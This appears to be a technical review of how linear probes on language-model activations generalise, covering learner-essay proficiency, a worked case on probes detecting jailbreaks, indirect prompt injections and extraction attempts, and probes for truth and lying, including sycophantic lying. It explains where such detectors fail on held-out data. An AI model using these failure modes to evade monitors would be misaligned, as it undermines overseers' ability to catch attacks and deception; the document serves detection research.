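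The baseline provides a check, since pooling and narrow ranges would lower its score too. If the probes had lost the same proportion of their score as the baseline, they would have reached 0.48 on held-out corpora. They reached only 0.37, so something besides pooling and narrow ranges probably lowered the probes' score. The check is rough because the baseline has confounds too. For example, exams often set a required length, which differs between exams.

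Predictions with the wrong average can lower kappa as much as predictions with too narrow a range. ICLE500 has an average level of 4.08, while the other eight corpora together average 2.97. A probe that ranked the ICLE500 essays perfectly, with the correct spread, but centred its predictions on 2.97 would have a kappa of 0.47. Adding about one level to every prediction would fix this completely. The published averages don't show how much of the real loss comes from a wrong average.

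Noise in the labels also limits kappa. If a share *ρ* of the variation in scores reflects real differences between essays and the rest is rating error, even a perfect scorer can't have a kappa much above √*ρ*. Uto estimates this ceiling from essays that two people rated. It averages 0.93 on ASAP, a collection of school essays, but 0.82 on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Some of the nine corpora may have even lower ceilings. In PEAPL2, for example, the label is the level of the student's course, so a weak essay by a student in a B2 class still counts as B2.

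### What changes when a corpus is held out

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing isn't a reliable way to find a general measure of proficiency, and suggest that the probes rely on language and topic. The results support the first claim if "reliable" means accurate on any new corpus, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause. English and Portuguese have two corpora each and the other five languages have one, so holding out one of those five corpora removes every text in its language. It usually also changes the topics, learners and mix of levels, and often the rating method. Some of these changes don't involve a spurious correlation, since corpora with different rating methods may not measure quite the same construct.

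Studies that change fewer things at once have found better results. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) held out each of the eight essay prompts in ASAP in turn and trained on essays about the other seven, all written by American students. Their probes were linear regressions on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information between tokens. Their best model, Qwen3-8B, had an average kappa of 0.654 across prompts when scores for separate qualities such as organisation and word choice were included, and 0.709 for overall essay quality alone. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite the result as about 0.67.

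Chi and colleagues published no random-split score for their probes, so their generalisation gap is unknown. Systems trained and tested on the same prompt offer a rough comparison. Uto fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on each ASAP prompt separately and obtained an average kappa of 0.752 for overall quality, while a stronger published system reached 0.817. The probes' 0.709 on unfamiliar prompts is modestly lower. It would probably be lower still if Chi and colleagues had not used the test essays to choose the best attention head from many candidates. Llama-2, one of their other models, has 1,024 heads.

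The contrast with the learner corpora suggests that new topics alone need not cause a severe drop. It can't show how much of the drop in the learner corpora comes from topic, because the two studies differ in other ways:

- Chi and colleagues gave the model the essay question along with each essay. Without the question, the average for Llama-2 fell from 0.652 to 0.576. The learner-corpus study gave the model the essay and a general instruction to assess its CEFR level, but not the original task.
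- They rescaled the training scores of every prompt to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences between marking scales. CEFR levels look like a common scale already, but different raters may apply them more or less strictly.
- The ASAP ratings appear to be less noisy. Two human raters had an average kappa of 0.75 on ASAP, compared with 0.50 on ELLIPSE.

Classifiers can also transfer across languages. Vajjala and Rama (2018), in *Experiments with Universal CEFR Classification*, trained classifiers on the German part of MERLIN and tested them on the Italian and Czech parts, which were rated on the same grid. The classifiers, which were not probes, used sequences of parts of speech or grammatical relations, which carry little topic vocabulary. The best had a weighted F1 of 0.758 on Italian and 0.653 on Czech, compared with 0.825 and 0.704 for classifiers trained and tested within each language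 on the same kinds of features. Kappa, calculated from the paper's published error counts, was about 0.61 for Italian and 0.64 for Czech.

Both kappas are well above the 0.37 that the probes averaged on held-out corpora, although Vajjala and Rama report only their best feature sets. Similar exams may explain some of this success, since the German and Italian texts come from the same testing institute. Text length alone gave an F1 of 0.553 on Italian after training on German, almost as high as the 0.578 it gave after training on Italian. Learners at the same level may write texts of similar length in both languages, but similar exam instructions could produce the same result.

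### Splits that separate topic from language

Translation is a good way to isolate the effect of language when the construct doesn't depend on how a text is written. Wiryadi (2026) tested probes for high-stakes conversations on Indonesian translations of the probes' test data. The average AUC on Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, and the drop on Gemma 3 12B was about as small. Translation wouldn't work for proficiency, because a fluent translation would repair the errors that mark a text as A2, so the learner corpora need splits between original texts.

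| Training data | Test data | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERLIN-de without one task from each exam level | those tasks | topic | language, rating grid, exam institute |
| MERLIN-de and MERLIN-cs | MERLIN-it | language, exam tasks | rating grid |
| COPLE2 | PEAPL2, and the reverse | topics, learners, source of the level | language |
| CEFR-ASAG | ICLE500, and the reverse | topic, rating method | language, French-speaking writers |

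The first split tests topic most directly, and MERLIN records the task behind each text. Holding out one task from every exam level still leaves the probe with examples from all the levels. Because each level has only a few tasks, the researcher should repeat the test with different combinations of tasks. If the score falls much more than it does when the same number of texts is held out at random, the probe depends on the subject or format of particular tasks. If the score stays about the same on this split but falls on MERLIN-it, language is a more likely cause, although the tasks also differ between the languages.

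Corpora that share a language help separate the effect of language from other differences between corpora. For example, a researcher could train a probe on all the other corpora and test it on PEAPL2, then repeat this with the COPLE2 texts replaced by equally many texts in other languages, at the same levels. If the score is higher with COPLE2, the probe benefits from having seen Portuguese, although the two corpora may also share topics. If the score is low either way, unfamiliarity with Portuguese isn't the main problem, and the course-based labels of PEAPL2 are worth checking.

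For each split, the researcher also needs the within-group ceiling of the test corpus. A held-out kappa of 0.40 is a poor result if that ceiling is 0.80, but a good one if it is 0.45.

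## A worked case: classifying malicious prompts

Each of the nine learner corpora contains several levels of proficiency, so a probe can't predict the level just by recognising the corpus. But in many datasets of malicious prompts, every prompt has the same label, so a probe that recognises the dataset can predict the label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity measured how much this inflates probes' scores, then looked for the cause and tried to remove it.

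### The data

The benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts are of several kinds. Harmful requests ask outright for dangerous help, while jailbreaks try to make a model ignore its safety rules. Indirect injections are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Extraction attempts try to obtain a secret the model has been told to keep. Merging the two extraction datasets mentioned earlier leaves 17 datasets for the held-out tests.

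| Kind of data | Datasets | Prompts | Malicious | Accuracy when each dataset is held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 2 | 920 | 100% | 70% |
| Jailbreaks | 2 | 3,244 | 94% | 71% |
| Indirect injections | 3 | 26,052 | 97% | 68% |
| Extraction attempts | 1 | 10,114 | 100% | 79% |
| Several kinds, with benign prompts | 4 | 23,782 | 41% | 81% |
| Ordinary emails, questions and instructions | 5 | 40,922 | 0% | 93% |

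The last column averages the published accuracies, weighted by dataset size. The six all-malicious and five all-benign datasets supply 61% of the prompts. A probe that only recognised the dataset, like the corpus-only probe in the earlier example, would have 90% accuracy and a pooled AUC of 0.974 on a random split of these prompts.

### The drop on held-out datasets

Fomin trained a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B after its final layer, at the last token of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 with five random folds and 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and on those the AUC was 0.997. The prompts in these test sets come from the same sources as the training prompts, so the test sets aren't necessarily a stricter check than random folds.

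Both AUCs are pooled, so accuracy on individual datasets is more informative. For the six with official test sets, it can be compared directly:

| Dataset | Malicious | Official test set | Held out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
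| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different pools of prompts. The held-out score uses the benchmark's own sample, which is capped at 10,000 prompts for most datasets, while the official test sets have no cap. For Mosscap, the pools contain 10,114 and 27,728 prompts. The deepset test set has only 116, so its accuracy has a standard error of almost four points, and the 2.5-point drop could easily be due to chance.

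A few held-out scores may also be too high. Fomin found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign prompts in the all-benign datasets. When one of these datasets is held out, copies of some of its prompts remain in the training data. Removing the copies would, if anything, widen the gap.

### Datasets with both labels

The drop on jayavibhav matters more than the one on Mosscap. Every Mosscap prompt is malicious, so a probe could classify them all correctly just by recognising the dataset. That wouldn't work on jayavibhav, where half of the prompts are benign. The probe must have learned some difference between jayavibhav's malicious and benign prompts that doesn't exist, or doesn't predict the label, in the other 16 datasets.

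An additional analysis in *When Benchmarks Lie* covers only datasets with both labels. It leaves out BIPIA, a large collection of indirect injections that is 95% malicious. On the remaining five datasets, the gap averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2, so single-label datasets can't fully explain the poor results.

The 12.5 points can't be compared with the 8.4 points of AUC, because the paper doesn't give the metric or layer for the 12.5. If the metric is accuracy weighted by dataset size, the figure probably comes from an earlier layer than the main results. Including BIPIA raises the average to 41.1 points, which would require a gap of about 91 points on BIPIA. The final-layer probe is 63.1% accurate on BIPIA when it is held out, so its gap there is at most 37 points. At layers 19 and 23, the accuracy is only 7% to 8%, so a 91-point gap is possible. The conclusion doesn't depend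 on this, since the four datasets with both labels in the table above have an average drop of 11.8 points at the final layer.

Some of the failures come from the threshold. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from a predicted probability of 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Using the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than one on jayavibhav, so there the probe had become worse at ranking malicious prompts above benign ones. The probe had both problems on BIPIA, where its AUC of 0.655 was the lowest of the six datasets with both labels. Its AUC was highest on SafeGuard, at 0.994.

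### Other language models

The gap also appeared in three other models:

| Model | AUC, random folds | AUC, held-out datasets | Published gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B actually imply a gap of 16.9. Testing on random folds doesn't reveal that the two Qwen models will do so much worse on new datasets. Larger models may not generalise better, despite the apparent pattern in the table, since Llama-3.3-70B reached only 0.910, about the same as the Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

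Probes on different models also fail on different datasets. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks through software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. On Llama-3.3-70B, the detection rate was 28.7% at layer 50 and 64.8% at the final layer. A good held-out result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a probe for the same purpose will work on another.

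### Holding out whole categories

When one dataset is held out, others of the same kind remain in the training data. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and their activations resemble each other more than they resemble those of other datasets. Fomin also held out entire categories to see how much the probe benefits from training on similar datasets.

| Category held out | Accuracy when only one dataset is held out | Accuracy when the whole category is held out |
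|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Trained without either collection of harmful requests, the probe missed more than half of them. Its earlier success on a new collection of harmful requests had depended on training with the other one. Results for the other categories changed much less, and overall accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. Accuracy on the LLMail emails rose by 9.9 points when the other two collections of indirect injections were removed from the training data.

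Datasets within a category differ so much that the category matters less than one might expect, and averaging over a category hides these differences. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 98.9% on InjecAgent to about 63% on BIPIA.

### Comparison with existing detectors

Held-out scores also allow a fairer comparison with detectors that other people trained. Fomin compared the probe with Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two safety classifiers from Meta, by setting the probe's threshold to match each classifier's false alarm rate on the benign datasets.

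| Detector | False alarms | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe at the same rate | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe at the same rate | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |

The probe detects far more indirect injections than Llama Guard, but far fewer harmful requests. At the lower rate of false alarms, it detects fewer jailbreaks and injections than Prompt Guard 2. Its random-split scores, which were close to 100%, would have made it look like the best choice everywhere. At its default threshold, it raised false alarms on 6.8% of benign prompts. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a plain-language account of the work, concludes that the probe should be only one part of a larger detection system.

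### A classifier that names the dataset

To check whether a probe could be recognising datasets, a researcher can train a second classifier on the same activations to predict which dataset each prompt came from. The method began in computer vision. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 collections a photograph came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing (reported in *Name that manufacturer*, 2020). In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Liu and He repeated the experiment with a modern network and three huge collections of web images, and their classifier was right 84.7% of the time.

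In Fomin's work on malicious prompts, a classifier that predicted each prompt's source dataset from final-layer activations was 89.1% accurate. Always guessing the largest dataset would give about 14%. Any probe trained on these activations could therefore use some information about a prompt's source.

Researchers disagree about what such a high accuracy means. Liu and He argue that their classifier learned meaningful features, because the features also transferred to other tasks. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the accuracy to traces of each image's original resolution, which survive when software resizes the images. They point out that a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the same three collections, while people averaged 45.4%. With prompts, too, the classifier might rely on formatting, subject matter or the kind of attack.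 Its accuracy doesn't show which of these it uses, or whether the probe for malicious prompts uses the same cue.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The individual entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Fomin therefore looked for confounds with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that converts each activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 entries into 131,072 features, with about 47 active on a typical token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as cats, Python code or feelings of regret, to use Zenity Labs' examples.

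On Llama-3.1-8B, training on these SAE features made the dataset classifier more accurate (96.6%) but made the probe for malicious prompts worse on held-out datasets (AUC 0.838). The SAE uses activations from layer 27 instead of the final layer, but this probably doesn't explain the results. With raw layer 27 activations, the dataset classifier was only 86.4% accurate, and the probe did slightly better on held-out datasets than it did with the final layer.

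### Coefficient retention

If a feature helps the probe only because of one dataset, its weight should shrink when that dataset leaves the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* turns this into a measure called coefficient retention. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* when the probe trains on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset *i*. Then

*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ

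Taking the minimum means that a single dataset is enough to give a feature a low value. Here are three invented features and three datasets, where B is a collection of ordinary emails:

| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions of weapons | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 |
| email layout | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 0.2/1.6 ≈ 0.13 |
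| polite greeting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4/0.8 = −0.50 |

The probe treats email layout as a sign of a benign prompt almost entirely because of dataset B. It treats polite greetings as evidence of an attack if the training data includes dataset C, and as evidence against one otherwise. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, so two of these three features would qualify.

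Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this definition. This share depends heavily on the cut-off. It is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. It also rises from 25% among the top 20 features to 43% among the top 200.

Eight of the 14 features were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they looked like useful signs of an attack until the relevant dataset was held out. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was held out. This division also depends heavily on the cutoff, since the second group would have 11 features at a ratio of 1.0 and one at 2.0.

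A feature can also have low retention without being a confound. Mosscap supplies nearly all the extraction attempts, so a feature for "asks for a password" would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though asking for a protected password is what the probe should detect in those prompts. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts. Reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly could help separate legitimate features from formatting quirks.

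Fomin also uses retention to explain individual decisions. A feature's contribution to a prompt's score is its activation times its weight, and multiplying this by retention lowers the rank of features that depend on one dataset. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The demoted features had much lower retention than the promoted ones, but the formula more or less guarantees this. No one has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

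### Removing the suspected features

Removing the 14 features made almost no difference to the results on held-out datasets, although it should have improved them if the features caused the gap. The average AUC over the datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. Fomin infers that other features carry the same information, so the probe loses little when some are removed, and therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

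Two further results suggest that the share of shortcuts is a poor predictor of generalisation. On Gemma-3-27B, 44% of the top 50 SAE features were shortcuts, more than on Llama-3.1-8B, but the SAE probe was still more accurate on held-out datasets than the probe on raw activations (76.2% versus 68.3%). On Llama-3.1-8B, reading the SAE features at the last token of the whole prompt instead of the last token of the user's message raised the share of shortcuts from 30% to 46%, but it also raised the average AUC on datasets with both labels from 0.867 to 0.904.

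### Removing the directions that identify a dataset

Another approach is to delete everything the dataset classifier relies on. Its weights for 17 datasets define 16 main directions in the space of activations. Fomin subtracted from each activation its component along these directions and trained the probe on what was left. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average over ten repeats, so the loss came from deleting the classifier's directions in particular.

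Deleting the directions that encode the source can make detection worse if those directions also help to detect malicious prompts. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that in the simplest case, with one unwanted direction and one useful one at cosine similarity *ρ*, deleting the unwanted direction leaves 1 − *ρ*² of the useful one's squared length. That is 91% at a similarity of 0.3 but only 36% at 0.8. In Fomin's experiment, the 16 directions contained 9.2% of the squared length of the malicious-prompt probe's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% that 16 random directions would contain.

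Single-label datasets make such an overlap likely. Suppose an activation has two entries, *h* for harmfulness and *s* for source, each either +1 or −1. One source is entirely malicious and the other entirely benign, so *h* and *s* always agree. A classifier trained to name the source will weight both entries equally, because this separates the two sources by the widest margin. Its direction is (1, 1), and deleting that direction turns (*h*, *s*) into

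((*h* − *s*)/2, (*s* − *h*)/2)

which is (0, 0) for every training text. Deleting the source has deleted harmfulness as well.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a more general result in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A classifier for an unwanted concept may use features needed for the main task if they widen the margin on the hardest examples, even when the concept's own features are enough to identify it perfectly. Projecting out the classifier's direction then damages the main task, and repeating the projection can eventually destroy all the information. In their experiments, more useful information was lost as the correlation between concept and label increased, until the main classifier was guessing. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a method that keeps more of the useful information while preventing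 any linear classifier from recovering the concept.

Fomin's result is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The average loss is small, but it includes a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Both datasets contain only malicious prompts, so these changes may reflect a shift in all the scores more than any gain or loss of information. Fomin describes the evidence as consistent with an overlap between the two sets of directions, but not as proof that the two kinds of information are causally entangled.

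### Seven attempted fixes

Deleting directions was one of seven fixes that Fomin tried, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Fix | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Set the SAE shortcuts to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Balance the two labels | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Weight prompts by 1/√*n* | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
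| Weight prompts by 1/*n* | −1.0 |
| Delete the dataset directions | −1.75 |

Here *n* is the size of the dataset a prompt comes from. These changes are in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from the 8.4-point gap in AUC. But the Llama probe was wrong on 18% of held-out prompts, and none of the fixes would remove more than a small part of those errors.

Training against a dataset classifier means learning a new representation from which the probe can detect malicious prompts but the dataset classifier can't tell which dataset a prompt came from. This raised average accuracy slightly, but the gain was unstable. Accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA and fell by 9 on Mosscap, and Fomin found no settings that both raised the average and gave steady results across random starting points. Kumar and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble here too, since a representation can still contain a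 concept that the concept classifier fails to detect. Fomin tuned the fixes reasonably well but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

All seven fixes use only the prompts already in the benchmark. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, added new training examples instead. They studied AI agents in four simulated applications, including banking and travel booking. For many of the attacks, they added the same conversation without the injected text, and a version with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. They then tested the probes on applications absent from training, using six open models.

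With the same type of classifier, the median rate of false alarms fell from 39% to 6% on conversations without an injection, and from 81% to 10% on the harmless notices. But the probe caught fewer attacks that lacked the special formatting, 58% instead of 89%. The AUC for separating conversations with an attack from the same conversations without it barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92. Much of the improvement in new applications therefore came from the probe giving lower scores overall. In applications that the probe had seen in training, the AUC rose more, from 0.92 to 0.98.

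## When the score drops: a confound or a construct that differs between domains

Fomin's probes for malicious prompts did worse on held-out datasets, but removing the suspected features didn't bring the score back. A drop alone doesn't show that a probe relied on a confound. There are at least six possible explanations:

- The probe used a confound that no longer predicts the label.
- The model encodes the construct differently in the new group, so the probe's direction misses it.
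- The label means something different in the new group.
- The new examples are harder, or their labels contain more errors.
- The scores have shifted relative to the threshold.
- The training groups had too little variety for the probe to find what they share with the new group.

Probes for truth and deception are a good test case because researchers disagree about whether language models have one general representation of truth or a separate one for each subject. A probe trained on statements about cities might fail on arithmetic because it learned something specific to the city data, a problem that better training data could fix. It might also fail because the model represents truth differently in arithmetic, in which case each subject may need its own probe.

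### The within-group ceiling

Before looking for the cause of a drop, a researcher needs to measure the within-group ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained and tested within the held-out group. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world changes between training and test data, calls measuring such drops "a crucial but subtle question", because it requires a suitable comparison.

Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95 on a random split and 0.70 on a held-out corpus. If the ceiling for that corpus (the AUC of a linear probe trained on it) is 0.72, the corpus is hard for any such probe, and a confound can explain little of the drop. If the ceiling is 0.94, the label can be linearly decoded from the activations, but the transferred probe uses the wrong direction.

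*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) measured this comparison with a single number, *recovered accuracy*. This is a transferred probe's accuracy on a dataset, divided by the test accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset and capped at 100%. The study trained about 1,440 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets, eight training methods and ten layers. The datasets ranged from film reviews to simple statements about which country a city is in. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe recovered 92.8% on average, although it was chosen partly by its performance on validation data from the same datasets.

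Recovered accuracy can look high even when a probe has learned nothing. If the ceiling on a two-choice dataset is 62.5%, guessing recovers 80% of it. Subtracting chance from both numbers solves this:

(accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A probe that recovers 80% of a 99.3% accuracy ceiling is 79.4% accurate and has 60% of the possible advantage over guessing. If the ceiling is 70%, the same recovery rate gives 56% accuracy and 30% of the possible advantage.

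The ceiling can be too low. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. These probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU probes may have overfitted, because they had about 4,000 training examples and each activation had 4,096 entries. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the ceiling with half the training data. If it falls clearly, more data would probably raise it.

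A ceiling can also be too high, because a probe trained within a group can use confounds peculiar to that group.

### Too little variety in training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would help. They collected 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task and trained probes on Llama-2-7b-chat to tell factually correct answers from incorrect ones. A logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82.3% accurate on that dataset but barely better than guessing on eight datasets from three other tasks.

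| Training data | Mean accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% |
| 41 datasets from 14 other tasks | 69.2% |
| The same, plus the other datasets from the test task | 71.4% |
| All 49 datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% |

Training on other tasks therefore closed 15 of the 25 points between the top and bottom rows. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the number of examples mattered much less than the number of datasets. The probe trained on 41 datasets has a recovered accuracy of 88% but keeps only 66% of the possible advantage over guessing.

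The bottom row may set the ceiling too high. More than half of the final gain comes from two datasets of news summaries. Accuracy on one of them, XSum, rose from 65.6% to 90.2% once the training data included it. Apart from these two, adding the test dataset to the training data raised accuracy on the other six datasets by only 4.4 points. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write false answers for many of their datasets. If GPT-4 also wrote the false summaries, the probe may have learned to recognise its style.

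A large collection of datasets can still lack variety. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents 163,016 transcripts in 28 families for training lie detectors. Nineteen of the families, with 76% of the transcripts, consist of existing datasets with follow-up questions added, so they may share features of that format. To test whether a lack of variety is the problem, a researcher can add training groups while keeping the total number of examples fixed. If the held-out score keeps rising, the original training data were too narrow.

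### Seven tasks with different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that more variety won't solve the problem because models encode truth differently in each task. They trained probes on three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The seven tasks were:

- general knowledge questions (NQ, SimpleQA and TriviaQA)
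- questions about a given passage (SQuAD)
- biology questions (BioASQ)
- arithmetic and mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K).

The probes transferred fairly well among the three sets of general knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh also had substantially lower AUCs than probes trained on the seventh. A more flexible classifier that combined 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe.

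Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair for TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well, was above 0.7. Across all pairs of tasks, similarity and transfer correlated at 0.59. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the remaining weights overlapped by less than 15%.

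These measurements are weaker evidence for separate encodings than the word "orthogonal" suggests. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√3,584 ≈ 0.017, so a similarity of 0.3 would be far above chance. Sparse training also picks somewhat arbitrarily among entries that carry the same information, so two probes can use different entries to measure the same thing. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer.

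The activations for different tasks also formed separate clusters, which makes the task easy to identify. The directions for truth could still be the same, because shifting all of a task's activations by the same amount doesn't change how a probe ranks that task's examples.

The poor transfer doesn't depend on the geometry, and resetting the threshold would not fix it. When trained on six tasks and used with the default threshold, the probes accepted an average of 34% of the wrong answers on the seventh task. A more cautious way of setting the threshold reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

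Bao and colleagues found better transfer, using clean statements about six topics instead of the model's own answers. Probes trained on affirmative statements had to classify the negated versions, such as "Paris is not in France". Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, those on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on all six. Success only required an AUC above 0.5, which is chance level. Every model read the same statements with the same labels, so differences in difficulty or labelling between the affirmative and negated statements can't explain why the larger model did better. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B also transferred from simple statements to pairs joined by "and" or "or", to trivia questions, and to questions about a passage in the prompt.

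### Directions of different generality

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model has some directions that track truth in many domains, some that track it in a few, and some that track it in only one. A probe trained on one domain may mix all three kinds, so poor transfer doesn't prove that a general direction is missing.

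Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B. Five of their datasets cover different types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as a lie.

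Within each domain, the probes had AUCs above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth transferred well to the others, with an AUC of 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts, for example. But they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them.

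They also found a much better predictor of transfer than ordinary cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are the weight vectors of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, their measure is

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

The weighted similarity depends most on the directions in which the activations vary most. Suppose two uncorrelated activation entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) on them. The ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 25)/26 ≈ −0.92, so the probes seem nearly opposite. But the second entry hardly varies, so both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first, and the weighted similarity is 99.75/100.25 ≈ 0.995.

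Weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This suggests that the low cosine similarities in Azizian and colleagues' study may exaggerate the differences between tasks. However, weighted similarity is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, another probe with similar scores must rank them well too. The measure accurately identifies which probes disagree, but it doesn't explain why they learned different things.

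Two probes can disagree on the same model and prompt. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which Llama-3.1-8B is supposed to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. Both probes were trained only on conversations with allies, one with the system prompt used in the test and the other with a different one. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the first had an AUC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. Since the second probe's direction worked for both allies and rivals, the first probe's failure doesn't mean that the model encoded the bit differently for rivals.

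### Does joint training reveal a common direction?

Ying and colleagues take the success of their jointly trained probe as confirmation that general truth directions exist. But a probe could also succeed in every training domain by adding up cues specific to each one.

Imagine a model with no general feature for truth. It has one cue, *c*₁, that is +1 for true statements about geography, −1 for false ones, and 0 for everything else. A second cue, *c*₂, does the same for arithmetic, and a third, *c*₃, for ethics. Joint training can produce this probe:

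score = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃

The joint probe is perfect in all three domains, although they share no cue. A probe trained only on geography has an AUC of 0.5 on the other two. The joint probe also has an AUC of 0.5 on a fourth domain with its own cue. An activation vector in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, which leaves room for many such cues. Azizian and colleagues found a similar result in practice, where a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes.

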